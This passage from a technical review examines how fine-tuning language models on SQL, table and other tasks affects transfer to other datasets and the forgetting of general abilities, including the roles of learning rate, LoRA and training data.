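The results on Spider were less consistent. CodeLlama 13B's alignment fell by 0.17, but the 7B model's rose by 0.23, from 0.58 to 0.81. The new score equals that of Spider's own training data. The BIRD data it was trained on scored only 0.49, so copying BIRD can't explain the rise. Perhaps any SQL training would have corrected some general fault in the 7B model's queries, but Rafiei and colleagues don't explain the rise.

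They also looked at Gretel questions that a model answered correctly before BIRD training and incorrectly afterwards. The table shows how many of the model's queries used each pattern before and after training, and how many BIRD training queries use that pattern.

| Pattern | Qwen2 7B | CodeLlama 7B | BIRD training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SUM` listed after another column | 129 → 13 | 120 → 72 | 35 |
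| `SUM` on its own | 63 → 209 | 55 → 95 | 1,168 |
| `COUNT(*)` | 109 → 49 | 141 → 0 | 371 |
| `COUNT` of a named column | 75 → 119 | 61 → 242 | 2,861 |
| `CASE WHEN` | 8 → 40 | 4 → 33 | 776 |
| `UNION` | 2 → 23 | 1 → 9 | 22 |

The change in `SUM` can easily produce a wrong answer. Suppose someone asks how many seats the ferries have on each route. The correct query is:

`SELECT route, SUM(seats) FROM ferries GROUP BY route;`

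The query returns 770 for North, 180 for South and 150 for Island. A model that has learned BIRD's pattern might write `SELECT SUM(seats) FROM ferries`, which returns 1,100, the total for the whole fleet.

The change in `COUNT` is mostly stylistic. `COUNT(*)` counts every row and `COUNT(name)` counts only rows with a name, but both return 5 on the ferry table because no names are missing. The change shows that the models imitated BIRD, but it probably caused few of the errors. Imitation does not explain the rise in `UNION`, which combines the results of two queries, because BIRD rarely uses `UNION`.

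These counts cover only questions on which the model got worse. They omit cases where the model adopted the same habits and still answered correctly, so they can't measure how much of the total loss came from copying.

### Can examples in the prompt undo the effect?

Rafiei and colleagues added three example queries to the prompt. In one set, one example had a template that also occurs in the target datasets, and in another set, two did. The fine-tuned models' average alignment was 0.61 with either set, the same as with no examples. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning overrides the prompt. However, the original models' alignment also barely changed, rising from 0.61 to at most 0.63, so the test does not show that fine-tuning made the models less responsive to examples.

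Examples in the prompt can matter much more when a dataset has unusual conventions. In *LLMSQL*, Pihulski, Charchut and colleagues (2025) tested models on a cleaned-up collection of simple, single-table questions. Many models not trained on it wrote subqueries and aliases, which the dataset never uses. One example in the prompt raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's score from 20.6% to 53.7%, and fine-tuning on the dataset raised it above 90%. Some of the gain from training on a dataset may therefore come from learning its conventions for writing queries, which doesn't help on a dataset with different ones.

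Query structures learned from the wrong dataset can also lower a model's score through the prompt. Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Reasoning and Generalization in Text-to-SQL via Self-Enhanced Fine-Tuning*, tested PURPLE, which predicts a query's structure and chooses prompt examples to match. Its predictor was tuned for Spider. PURPLE raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on Spider from 75.3% to 81.9% but lowered its score on BIRD from 45.4% to 36.3%. The drop on BIRD is far larger than sampling error and fits Rafiei and colleagues' argument about structure, although the language model's own weights did not change.

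### What templates leave out

Templates contain no table or column names, so a query that adds up `year_built` instead of `seats` can have the correct template but return the wrong result. In *SQLoom*, Fu, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on Spider with ordinary SFT and sorted the model's 211 errors on Spider's development set by type. Choosing the wrong column was the most common error on all but the easy questions.

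Rafiei and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is purely syntactic and that they tested only small and medium-sized models, the largest with 14 billion weights. They also used only three target datasets, so a quirk of one dataset could account for much of the correlation. Computing the ratio requires SQL queries from both datasets, so it can't predict transfer to a different task such as table question answering.

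The researchers propose estimating alignment from a small sample of target queries, so that a company could choose its training data cheaply. Alignment usually changed in the same direction on the sample as on the full set. But after training on BIRD, Qwen2 1.5B's alignment with BIRD rose by 0.04 on the full set and fell by 0.04 on the sample.

### Reworded questions and a different training objective

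Changing the training objective can improve transfer, as can choosing similar training data. In ordinary SFT, a small mistake that changes the answer may add very little to the loss. Fu and colleagues' SQLoom adds a second loss that compares correct outputs with wrong ones that differ in a single place.

Suppose a question asks for the seats on North-route ferries built in 2010 or later. The correct condition is `year_built >= 2010`, and a likely mistake is `year_built > 2010`. Both return 530 on the ferry table, because no ferry dates from 2010. SQLoom's software creates altered databases until it finds one on which the two queries give different results, for example by adding a ferry built in 2010. It can then use the pair for training, with the loss

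ℓ = −log( Σ_correct exp(βr) / Σ_all exp(βr) )

Here r measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the model makes the given tokens than it did after a short warm-up. β controls how sharply the loss separates correct outputs from wrong ones. The loss falls as the correct outputs become more likely relative to the wrong ones.

Fu and colleagues tested SQLoom on three variants of Spider. Spider-Syn rewords the questions, Spider-Realistic makes them more conversational, and Spider-DK requires extra domain knowledge. SQLoom scored at most 0.6 points lower on these than on the original questions. Systems that call a general model several times per question lost 8.8 to 12.1 points on Spider-DK.

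SQLoom also beat ordinary SFT on the same training data by 8.8 points when trained on Spider and tested on BIRD, and by 5.8 points when trained on BIRD and tested on Spider. These figures compare the two training methods with each other rather than with the starting model, so they do not show whether ordinary SFT helped or harmed performance on the other dataset.

When trained and tested on the same dataset, SQLoom beat SFT by 8.8 points on Spider and 10.3 on BIRD. Its advantage therefore carried over fully from Spider to BIRD, but only about half of it carried over from BIRD to Spider. This complicates Rafiei and colleagues' account, because how well the same training queries transfer can depend on what the model learns from them. SQLoom also averages the trained weights with the original ones to limit forgetting, which may have contributed to the result.

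### New schemas

The same data can have many schemas. For example, a hospital might keep patients and diagnoses in one table and later split them into two. In *EvoSchema*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) changed BIRD's schemas in ten ways while keeping the questions the same. Changes to whole tables, such as splitting or merging them, hurt accuracy much more than changes to columns. Models trained on several versions of each schema did better on the altered databases than models trained only on the originals, and the largest gain for any type of change was 33 points.

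This agrees with Rafiei and colleagues in one respect, because splitting a table requires a query with a different structure. But fine-tuning is not the only cause of the problem. In *Same Data, Different Schemas*, Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande (2026) gave four leading models the same questions about the same data under different but equivalent schemas. The models' queries often returned very different results, even though the models had no special training on one schema. Describing the underlying entities and relationships in the prompt helped somewhat. The researchers compared the results with each other rather than with reference answers, so they measured inconsistency, not accuracy.

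### Other SQL dialects

Database systems use different versions of SQL, known as dialects. To get the year from a date, SQLite uses `strftime('%Y', date)`, while MySQL uses `YEAR(date)`. Spider and BIRD are written mainly for SQLite.

In *Closing the Cross-Dialect Gap*, Royer, Oester and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Ministral-3-8B on about a million SQLite queries, most of them synthetic and the rest from BIRD's training set. The table gives the model's execution accuracy, in percent, when writing queries in four dialects before and after fine-tuning.

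| Dialect | BIRD | Spider |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite | 53.3 → 61.2 | 82.0 → 85.3 |
| PostgreSQL | 49.7 → 52.4 | 74.7 → 78.3 |
| MySQL | 49.9 → 57.4 | 80.8 → 81.5 |
| ClickHouse | 38.4 → 50.3 | 69.4 → 77.6 |

All eight scores rose, although the model trained on only one of the dialects and on no Spider questions. Some of the gains are uncertain. On BIRD's 1,534 questions, the 95% interval for the PostgreSQL gain is −0.8 to +6.2 points, which includes zero. For Spider in SQLite, which tests transfer to a new dataset in the same dialect, the interval is +0.1 to +6.5 points. The 11.9-point gain on BIRD in ClickHouse is well outside sampling error.

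These results are better than the losses on Gretel after BIRD training. The amount and variety of data may explain the difference. Royer and colleagues used about 100 times as many examples as BIRD's training set contains, drawn from a collection covering more than 16,000 synthetic databases. They did not test a smaller set, so this explanation is a guess.

Even so, the fine-tuned model was still 10.9 points worse on BIRD in ClickHouse than in SQLite. Royer and colleagues nearly closed this gap by training a second copy of the model to write query plans. A plan lists operations that don't depend on the SQL dialect, such as reading the ferry table, keeping the North-route ferries built after 2010, and adding up their seats. Ordinary software then translates the plan into SQL. With the same questions and amount of training, this copy scored between 63.5% and 65.2% on BIRD in all four dialects.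 Before training, it scored only about 16% with plans.

General models also lose accuracy outside SQLite. In *PolySQL*, Perlitz, Venezian and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models without fine-tuning them and reported an average drop of 10.1%. Averaging their scores for the individual models gives a slightly larger drop, from 48.8% in SQLite to 36.5% in five other dialects. An AI judge attributed 61% of the new failures to faulty logic and only 8% to syntax. However, the judge was told to look for logic errors first, and to count some data-type mistakes as logic errors even when the database rejected the query. Differences between dialects may therefore cause more of the failures than the 8% suggests.

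### Correcting the training data

Errors in a dataset can also limit transfer. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) compares two copies of a 235-billion-weight Qwen3 model, one trained on the original BIRD questions and the other on a corrected version. The second copy was 11.8% more accurate on the SQLite part of Spider 2.0, a separate benchmark based on business workflows, and 14.0% more accurate on the part that uses the Snowflake dialect. Both were trained with reinforcement learning, so the size of the benefit may differ for SFT. Fu and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they replaced Spider's training set with a version that had 378 corrected annotations and added schema descriptions. Accuracy on the official Spider tests rose by 1.2 and 1.4 points.

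## Do models specialised in tables lose other abilities, and is the learning rate to blame?

Models specialised in tables often do worse on other tasks than the models they started from. A high learning rate explains much of the loss, but some models lose skills even when trained at a low rate, and a rate low enough to protect old skills can be too low for the model to learn new facts. Deng and Mihalcea (2025), in *Rethinking Table Instruction Tuning*, compared three published table models with their starting models, then trained one of their own at a lower rate.

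### Losses in three published table models

The developers of the three models had updated all the weights, using very different amounts of data.

| Model | Starting model | Training examples | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TableLLaMA | LongLoRA 7B, a variant of Llama 2 | 2 million | 6 |
| TableLLM | CodeLLaMA 13B Instruct | 309,000 | 6 |
| TableBenchLLM | LLaMA 3.1 8B, a raw model | 20,000 | 3 |

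Deng and Mihalcea tested table skills on 500 questions from Table-Syn, a synthetic dataset that none of the three models had been trained on. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions such as "return the answer in JSON format". The other four tests are multiple-choice: MMLU covers 57 subjects, MMLU-Pro is a harder version, AI2ARC has school-level questions, and GPQA has science questions written by experts. The table gives each score, in percent, before and after the models were trained on table tasks.

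| Test | TableLLaMA | TableLLM | TableBenchLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-Syn | 2.40 → 0.00 | 33.40 → 18.40 | 13.40 → 9.00 |
| IFEval | 31.41 → 25.78 | 48.32 → 30.46 | 32.13 → 32.85 |
| MMLU | 44.22 → 30.27 | 44.69 → 35.90 | 62.08 → 52.67 |
| MMLU-Pro | 17.51 → 12.33 | 19.66 → 15.36 | 13.86 → 17.84 |
| AI2ARC | 42.24 → 30.89 | 48.72 → 34.81 | 74.40 → 53.50 |
| GPQA | 23.66 → 23.44 | 24.78 → 24.11 | 28.12 → 27.01 |

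Sixteen of the 18 scores fell. TableLLM fell 15 points on Table-Syn, well beyond sampling error (95% interval −20.4 to −9.6 points).

Some starting scores were too low to fall much. TableLLaMA's starting model answered only 12 of the 500 Table-Syn questions correctly. On GPQA, which has four options per question, all three starting models were already close to the 25% that guessing would give. TableBenchLLM's steady IFEval score is also weak evidence that fine-tuning did no harm, because it started from a base model that was already poor at following instructions.

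A test on which guessing earns points can also make a large loss look small. MMLU questions have four options too, so guessing scores about 25%, and TableLLaMA's lead over guessing fell from about 19 points to 5.

For the multiple-choice tests, Deng and Mihalcea compared the probabilities that each model gave to the option letters instead of asking for a written reply. Badly formatted replies therefore can't explain the falls on MMLU and AI2ARC, though they do explain some failures on the other two tests. When asked for five famous mothers in JSON, TableLLM wrote Python code that loads a data file. On a Table-Syn question about a missing cell, TableBenchLLM named the right row but did not put it in JSON. These scores alone don't show whether an ability is gone or only unused.

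### What happens at lower learning rates?

All three developers had used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. To see whether this was too high, Deng and Mihalcea fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct at rates from 1 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁵. They used TabFact (the fact-checking set described earlier), HiTab (questions with short answers) and FeTaQA (questions answered in full sentences).

Learning rates of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ worked best. They improved the table scores and left MMLU and IFEval scores nearly unchanged. At 1 × 10⁻⁷, the model kept its general abilities but learned less about tables. At 1 × 10⁻⁵, half the rate used to train the published models, MMLU and IFEval scores fell sharply.

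The researchers repeated the test on four other models, training each on 1,500 examples for three passes. Each cell gives MMLU followed by IFEval.

| Model | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.1 / 47.8 | 46.6 / 35.3 | 46.0 / 39.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.5 / 75.8 | 73.8 / 49.3 | 73.5 / 41.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.5 / 52.3 | 35.0 / 33.1 | 24.9 / 27.7 |
| Phi 3 Small 7B | 70.5 / 71.2 | 74.9 / 68.7 | 73.3 / 63.0 |

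These runs are better evidence about the learning rate than the published models, because only the rate changes along each row. They show that a higher rate can do serious damage with very little data, and that the damage depends on the model and the skill. Qwen lost 34 points on IFEval and nothing on MMLU, while Mistral dropped to the level of guessing on MMLU. Phi's scores held up until the rate reached 5 × 10⁻⁵, where it scored 49.1 on MMLU and 28.8 on IFEval.

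The training data matter as well. Deng and Mihalcea trained LLaMA on 500 examples from one dataset at a time, again for three passes.

| Training data | MMLU at 1 × 10⁻⁶ | MMLU at 1 × 10⁻⁵ | IFEval at 1 × 10⁻⁶ | IFEval at 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabFact | 66.7 | 30.0 | 77.7 | 25.7 |
| HiTab | 66.4 | 62.9 | 78.2 | 29.7 |
| FeTaQA | 65.8 | 63.7 | 77.8 | 31.4 |

At the higher learning rate, training on any of the datasets ruined instruction following, but only TabFact ruined the model's MMLU score. The researchers suspect that LLaMA had seen many questions and answers in its earlier instruction training but few claims to verify, so training on TabFact changed the model more. They did not test this idea.

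Most of the improvement on table tasks came within about the first 200 training examples. Deng and Mihalcea think the model improves its table reasoning in this phase and later mainly fits the quirks of each dataset. Their figures suggest a simpler reason for part of the early gain. Qwen 2.5 scored 8.5% on TabFact after 90 examples and 69.7% after 150. TabFact has only two possible verdicts, so guessing would score about 50%, and a model scoring 8.5% must have given no verdict the scorer could accept in most of its replies. The jump probably came from learning to give one.

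### TAMA, a table model trained at a low rate

Deng and Mihalcea used these results to build TAMA. They took 200 examples from each of 13 table datasets, 2,600 in all, and trained LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct on them for two passes at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HiTab | 32.83 | 63.51 |
| WikiSQL | 20.43 | 68.31 |
| KVRET | 50.80 | 43.94 |
| Table-Syn (not in training) | 53.60 | 64.93 |
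| MMLU | 66.04 | 66.99 |
| AI2ARC | 80.89 | 81.23 |
| IFEval | 79.62 | 74.70 |

TAMA improved on 12 of the 13 datasets. It got worse on KVRET, even though it had trained on 200 KVRET examples. In KVRET, the model writes an in-car assistant's next reply from a table of appointments, weather or places. TAMA got worse possibly because most of the other datasets call for a short answer or a statement of fact, whereas a good KVRET reply may be a question, such as what time to set a reminder for.

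The gain on Table-Syn is larger than sampling error would explain, with a 95% interval from +5.3 to +17.4 points, and TAMA kept its general knowledge. It still lost 4.9 points on IFEval, so the low learning rate reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it.

The amount of training matters as well as the rate. A third pass through the same data at the same rate cut the Table-Syn score from 64.93 to 52.56, slightly below where the model had started. At half the rate, the score stayed around 64 or 65 for all six passes the researchers tried.

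On MMTU, a broader benchmark of table tasks, TAMA's small-scale training did not reliably help, and two of its three starting models scored higher without it. LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct scored 25.3 before table training, while two versions of TAMA built on it scored 21.1 and 16.9. Scores for newer models changed little, from 28.5 to 27.6 for Qwen 2.5 and from 32.9 to 33.9 for Qwen 3. TAMA still avoided most of the damage seen in older table models, which scored far lower, with TableLLaMA at 0.0, TableLLM at 2.5 and TableBenchLLM at 3.4.

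### The same data on different starting models

Published table models differ in both training data and starting model, so comparing them can't show which of the two explains a difference in their results. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *What Really Matters for Table LLMs?* by training Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B and Phi 3 Small on the data behind each of four table models: TableLLaMA, TableLLM, TableBenchLLM and Table-GPT. They tested the 12 resulting models on 16 table benchmarks. After trying eight learning rates, they chose 5 × 10⁻⁷, one-fortieth of the rate that Deng and Mihalcea had criticised.

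The researchers averaged each model's scores on tasks outside its training data. The starting model accounted for 81.6% of the variation among the 12 averages, and the training data for 13.8%. These shares depend heavily on Phi, which was stronger than the other two starting models before any table training. With only Mistral and OLMo in the comparison, the starting model's share drops to 35.6% and the training data's share rises to 53.6%.

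These are shares of the final score, not of the change from the starting score. If table training had no effect, the starting model would account for 100%. A large share therefore shows that most of the differences between the finished models existed before the table training, but not that the training was harmless.

The individual scores do show harm. TableLLaMA's data, as used here, consisted of examples from FeTaQA, HiTab and TabFact. Across the 13 other benchmarks, 25 of the scores for the three models trained on this data fell and 14 rose, despite the low learning rate. Scores could fall even on another dataset for the same task. InfoTabs and TabFact both test fact-checking, but training on TabFact with the other two datasets raised the TabFact score and lowered the InfoTabs score.

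| Starting model | TabFact (in training) | InfoTabs (not in training) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 62.3 → 86.8 | 42.8 → 27.7 |
| OLMo | 38.2 → 83.8 | 21.4 → 15.0 |
| Phi | 65.3 → 86.2 | 62.3 → 54.3 |

*Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint of the study, concludes from such cases that chasing record scores on a single dataset can be meaningless.

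The same training can also help one model and harm another. On WikiTableQuestions, TableLLaMA's data raised Phi from 29.7% to 46.3% but lowered Mistral from 27.9% to 23.8% and OLMo from 19.4% to 6.7%. Table layout may have caused the two falls. That evaluation used HTML tables, which was probably not the layout the models had trained on. When the researchers repeated TableLLaMA's original evaluation, the same Mistral and OLMo models scored 47.4% and 38.8% on WikiTableQuestions. Phi scored about the same in both evaluations.

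None of the 12 models lost more than 1.9 points on MMLU, which tests general knowledge. The change in instruction following, measured by IFEval, depended on the starting model. All four Mistral versions lost between 20 and 30 points, the OLMo versions changed by less than 4 points in either direction, and the Phi versions improved by about 3 to 9 points.

Mistral's drop on IFEval is the clearest evidence in these studies against blaming the learning rate alone. In Deng and Mihalcea's runs, Mistral started at 58.8% and scored 57.8% after training on 1,500 examples at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. At the same rate, but with TableBenchLLM's 20,000 examples, it scored 31.8%. With three passes over the data and 16 examples per update, the first run made about 280 updates and the second about 3,750. The extra updates may explain the drop, since many small updates can change a model as much as a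 few large ones, but the two runs also used different data.

### Does a low rate also protect models outside tables?

Large losses also occur in models fine-tuned for tasks other than tables. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning lowered scores on general abilities, such as following instructions and understanding other languages, by an average of 33.2 points. In one test that combined two skills, a model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following the format instructions.

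In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that many reports of severe loss come from studies that used high learning rates, such as 5 × 10⁻⁶ or 2 × 10⁻⁵. They fine-tuned several small models on two tasks that the models did badly on at first. In MedCalc, a model reads a note about a patient and calculates a medical score. In ESCI, it classifies a product as an exact match for a shopper's search, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. The researchers measured general ability with school maths problems, a programming test and IFEval.

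At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, the models usually kept most of their general ability and learned the new task about as well as at higher rates. The safe range was wider when the ESCI examples contained only the label, with no written reasoning, and 5 × 10⁻⁶ then did about as well as 1 × 10⁻⁶.

Lin and colleagues explain both results with a theory about the loss. Suppose that training lowers the loss on the new task by a fixed amount Δ, in steps of size λ. Under their assumptions, the loss on general text rises by at most

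k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. As an invented example, let Δ be 1, k₁ be 0.1 and k₂ be 0.5. With λ at 0.8 the limit is 0.5, and with λ at 0.1 it is 0.15. Smaller steps lower the limit, but they can't bring it below k₁Δ, which is 0.1 here. So even in theory, a low rate does not guarantee that nothing is lost. The formula is also only a ceiling, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

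A companion result concerns hard tokens, meaning those to which the model gives a low probability. If s is the average number of hard tokens per example and ε is the largest general loss that the developer will accept, the largest safe step is proportional to

ε/√s

If adding written reasoning raises s from 1 to 9, the largest safe step falls to a third of its original size. This fits the ESCI result, because a label on its own contains few tokens of any kind.

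It fits the table results less well. TabFact's answers are a single word, "entailed" or "refuted", and FeTaQA's are full sentences, yet at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, training on TabFact lowered MMLU scores far more than training on FeTaQA did. The theorem assumes that datasets differ only in their number of hard tokens, but real datasets differ in other ways too. Deng and Mihalcea's idea that unfamiliar tasks force larger changes to the model could account for the difference.

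### When is a low rate not enough?

In some of Lin and colleagues' experiments, a low learning rate still caused a noticeable loss of general ability, and in others it taught the new task less well than a higher rate. So they proposed TALR, which gives less weight in the loss to hard tokens, those to which the model assigns a low probability. In a simple version, a token's weight equals its probability, so a token with a probability of 0.8 gets 80 times the weight of one with 0.01. As the model learns, hard tokens become more probable and gain weight.

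On MedCalc, with a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, TALR raised three models' average general score from 69.2% to 71.7% but lowered their average MedCalc score from 53.4% to 50.1%. Lin and colleagues conclude that no method they tried completely removes the trade-off between old and new skills.

The trade-off gets worse when the training data contain facts the model can't already know. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught two models the life stories of invented authors, then tested them with multiple-choice questions. The table shows accuracy on those questions, followed by the average change in points on four general tests.

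| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5 | 52.8 |
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5 / −9.6 | 83.3 / −9.0 |
| SFT at a low rate | 65.8 / −1.5 | 69.5 / −1.4 |
| TALR | 62.5 / −2.5 | 63.3 / −4.8 |
| FINCH | 83.3 / +0.1 | 84.3 / −1.2 |

The low learning rate prevented most of the forgetting, but it also prevented more than half of the learning on Qwen. TALR failed for a related reason. It gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and the names and facts that the model is supposed to learn from the biographies are exactly such tokens.

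FINCH, Prashant and colleagues' own method, changes the learning rate during training. They prove, under assumptions that keep the network's inputs and weights within limits, that one update can raise the loss on old tasks by at most

C₁η√L + C₂η²L

where η is the learning rate, L is the current loss on the new data, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. With a fixed rate, this limit is highest at the start of training, when the new material is least familiar. FINCH sets the rate to

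η = κ/√L

for a constant κ that the researchers choose by trial. When the loss is 4, the rate is κ/2. When the loss has fallen to 0.25, the rate is 2κ. In both cases η√L equals κ, so the main part of the limit stays the same throughout.

Across biographies, chemistry and Galician, FINCH reduced forgetting by an average of 93% compared with ordinary SFT and learned the new tasks about equally well. This supports the view that the learning rate causes much of the harm, but it also suggests that the rate may only need to be low while the loss is high. The rest of the time, a model may be able to train at a fairly high rate without much forgetting.

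### Does LoRA forget less than full fine-tuning?

LoRA has a reputation for protecting old skills. Biderman and colleagues (2024) reported that it learned less than full fine-tuning but also forgot less. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, got the same result when they ran each method only at its best learning rate for the new task.

The result changed when Liu and colleagues compared many learning rates and saved copies of the models at several points in training. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on three kinds of task and Llama 2 7B on mathematics. For any LoRA model, they could find a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA learns less and forgets less, but this does not show that LoRA gives special protection against forgetting, because full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate has the same effect.

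Their result depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Full fine-tuning did better when it used the same optimiser as the model's original training. With a simpler optimiser, GPT-2 forgot considerably more for the same amount of learning, so the learning rate is not the only training setting that affects forgetting.

Fine-tuning with LoRA can cause forgetting. In Prashant and colleagues' biography test, it lowered Qwen's general scores by 7.4 points and Llama's by 5.3, while ordinary SFT lowered them by 9.6 and 9.0. The models learned almost as much with LoRA as with SFT. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that a LoRA model had lost about 5.5 points by the time it had learned the most from a set of maths problems.

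Deng and Mihalcea showed how much the learning rate matters for LoRA by training LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct on the same 1,500 table examples at different rates. The model scored 79.6% on IFEval before this training.

| LoRA learning rate | TabFact | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.2 | 66.1 | 80.2 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 73.8 | 67.0 | 77.0 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 75.6 | 67.4 | 71.2 |
| 1 × 10⁻³ | 73.6 | 59.0 | 38.7 |

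Raising the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻³ did not improve the TabFact score and halved the IFEval score. A rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ worked well for full fine-tuning but was too low for LoRA to learn much. In one of Lin and colleagues' comparisons, which used that rate for both methods, LoRA averaged 18.1% on MedCalc and ordinary SFT averaged 53.4%. The low rate probably explains most of this gap.

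A model that forgets less can still be less accurate overall. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an experiment in which BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned several classification tasks one after another. Average forgetting of the earlier tasks was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But the fully fine-tuned model had higher average accuracy at the end, 64.5% against 59.5%.

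## How often do other tasks help or harm each other, and can it be predicted?

Training a model on one task raises its scores on other tasks slightly more often than it lowers them. In two recent studies of tasks outside SQL and tables, about 60% of the changes were gains, and the average change was just under one percentage point. But individual changes in one of the studies ranged from a 58-point drop to a 26-point gain. No measure researchers have tried so far reliably predicts individual changes.

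### Building a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix is a table showing how training a model on each of several source tasks changes its score on each of several target tasks. To build one, researchers test the starting model on every target task, train a separate copy on each source task, then test every copy on every target task and record the change from the starting score.

In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B, a raw model, with LoRA on 10,000 examples from each of nine datasets. The matrix below shows their results for five of the nine. MetaMath consists of maths problems with worked solutions, and its test is GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Magicoder is a programming dataset. In the other three, the model labels Flipkart reviews as positive, neutral or negative, Amazon reviews with one to five stars, and IMDB reviews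 as positive or negative. The top row gives the starting scores in percent, and the other rows give changes in percentage points.

| Trained on | GSM8K | Magicoder | Flipkart | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting score) | 9.8 | 21.6 | 63.6 | 31.8 | 51.5 |
| MetaMath | +35.2 | −1.1 | −17.5 | −10.2 | −1.8 |
| Magicoder | +9.4 | +7.8 | +7.4 | −3.7 | −0.3 |
| Flipkart | +4.8 | +0.3 | +29.1 | +6.9 | +25.7 |
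| Amazon | +3.2 | +0.9 | −23.6 | +29.5 | +17.6 |
| IMDB | +3.0 | +0.6 | +22.0 | −0.4 | +40.0 |

Each row shows how training on one task affects all the others, and each column shows which training helps a given task. The diagonal shows each model's gain on the task it was trained on, from +35.2 at the top left to +40.0 at the bottom right.

Training on Amazon lowered the Flipkart score by 23.6 points, even though both datasets contain product reviews. Training on code helped with maths, but not the reverse.

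Researchers were building transfer matrices before today's chat models existed. Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2020) tested 110 pairs of tasks on the language model RoBERTa, and Vu and colleagues (2020) covered 33 tasks with a similar model, BERT. Both groups trained the model on the source task and then on the target task before testing it. They therefore measured whether the source task helped the model learn the target task, but not how it affects a skill that gets no further training.

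### How large is the usual effect?

Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025), in *Donors and Recipients*, built a much larger matrix. They used nine instruction-following models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights each. Their four benchmarks were ARC-Challenge (science questions), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and Global-MMLU-Lite (knowledge of many subjects). Each covered the same 11 languages, giving 44 combinations of task and language.

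The researchers trained each model with LoRA on one combination at a time, three times per combination, and tested it on all 44, for a total of 1,188 training runs. Each language had different training and test questions, so no model was tested on a translation of a question it had trained on.

| Target | Average change | Median change | Share that rose | Share that fell by 1 point or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
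| Same task, another language | +1.25 | +0.50 | 66.4% | 7.1% |
| Another task, same language | +0.81 | +0.17 | 56.9% | 11.4% |
| Another task, another language | +0.78 | +0.17 | 57.7% | 9.5% |

Overall, 59.7% of scores rose, and the average change was a gain of 0.89 points. The medians are much lower than the averages because a minority of large gains pulls the averages up. On tasks other than the one used for fine-tuning, the typical change was close to zero.

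The training also had a small effect. Dymkiewicz and colleagues report that a model gained about 62% as much in another language as on the combination of task and language it had trained on. This implies a gain of only about two points on the trained combination, so large effects on other combinations would have been surprising.

Training on TruthfulQA helped other tasks most, but TruthfulQA was also the task most easily harmed by training on others. Training on Global-MMLU-Lite barely helped other tasks, though its own scores rose after training on them. The effect of TruthfulQA training also varied by model, with large gains on other tasks for Gemma 3 4B but small gains and sometimes losses for the Qwen models.

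The full matrix from Krishna and colleagues covers nine training tasks and ten test tasks. Leaving out each model's own task, 49 of the 80 remaining changes are gains, and the average change is again just under one point, but the spread is far wider. Their models gained between 8 and 50 points on the tasks they trained on, and the changes on other tasks were correspondingly large. The largest came from MNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Training on MNLI cut the Flipkart score from 63.6% to 5.9%.

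In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) varied the starting model more widely. They launched 1,070 training runs on 12 raw models with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights, using ten datasets and usually 1,000 examples from each. Their 12 tests covered maths, programming, knowledge, exam questions and conversation.

The results depended on the source of the training data. Alpaca and UltraChat, two collections of general requests with full replies, raised scores on most tests. Data from FLAN, a collection of older language tasks, lowered most scores. The exception was Natural Questions, which is part of FLAN. Training on maths mainly helped with maths, while training on Magicoder helped with code and a wider range of other tests.

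The results from Harada and colleagues can't be compared in points with those of the other two studies, because the team rescaled the changes on each test to run from −1 to 1 before plotting them. Their summary shows which datasets did best and worst, but not the size of the average effect.

### Why the averages differ

Studies disagree about the average gain partly because they choose different targets. In the matrix from Krishna and colleagues, leaving out the Flipkart column raises the average gain from just under 1 point to about 2.5.

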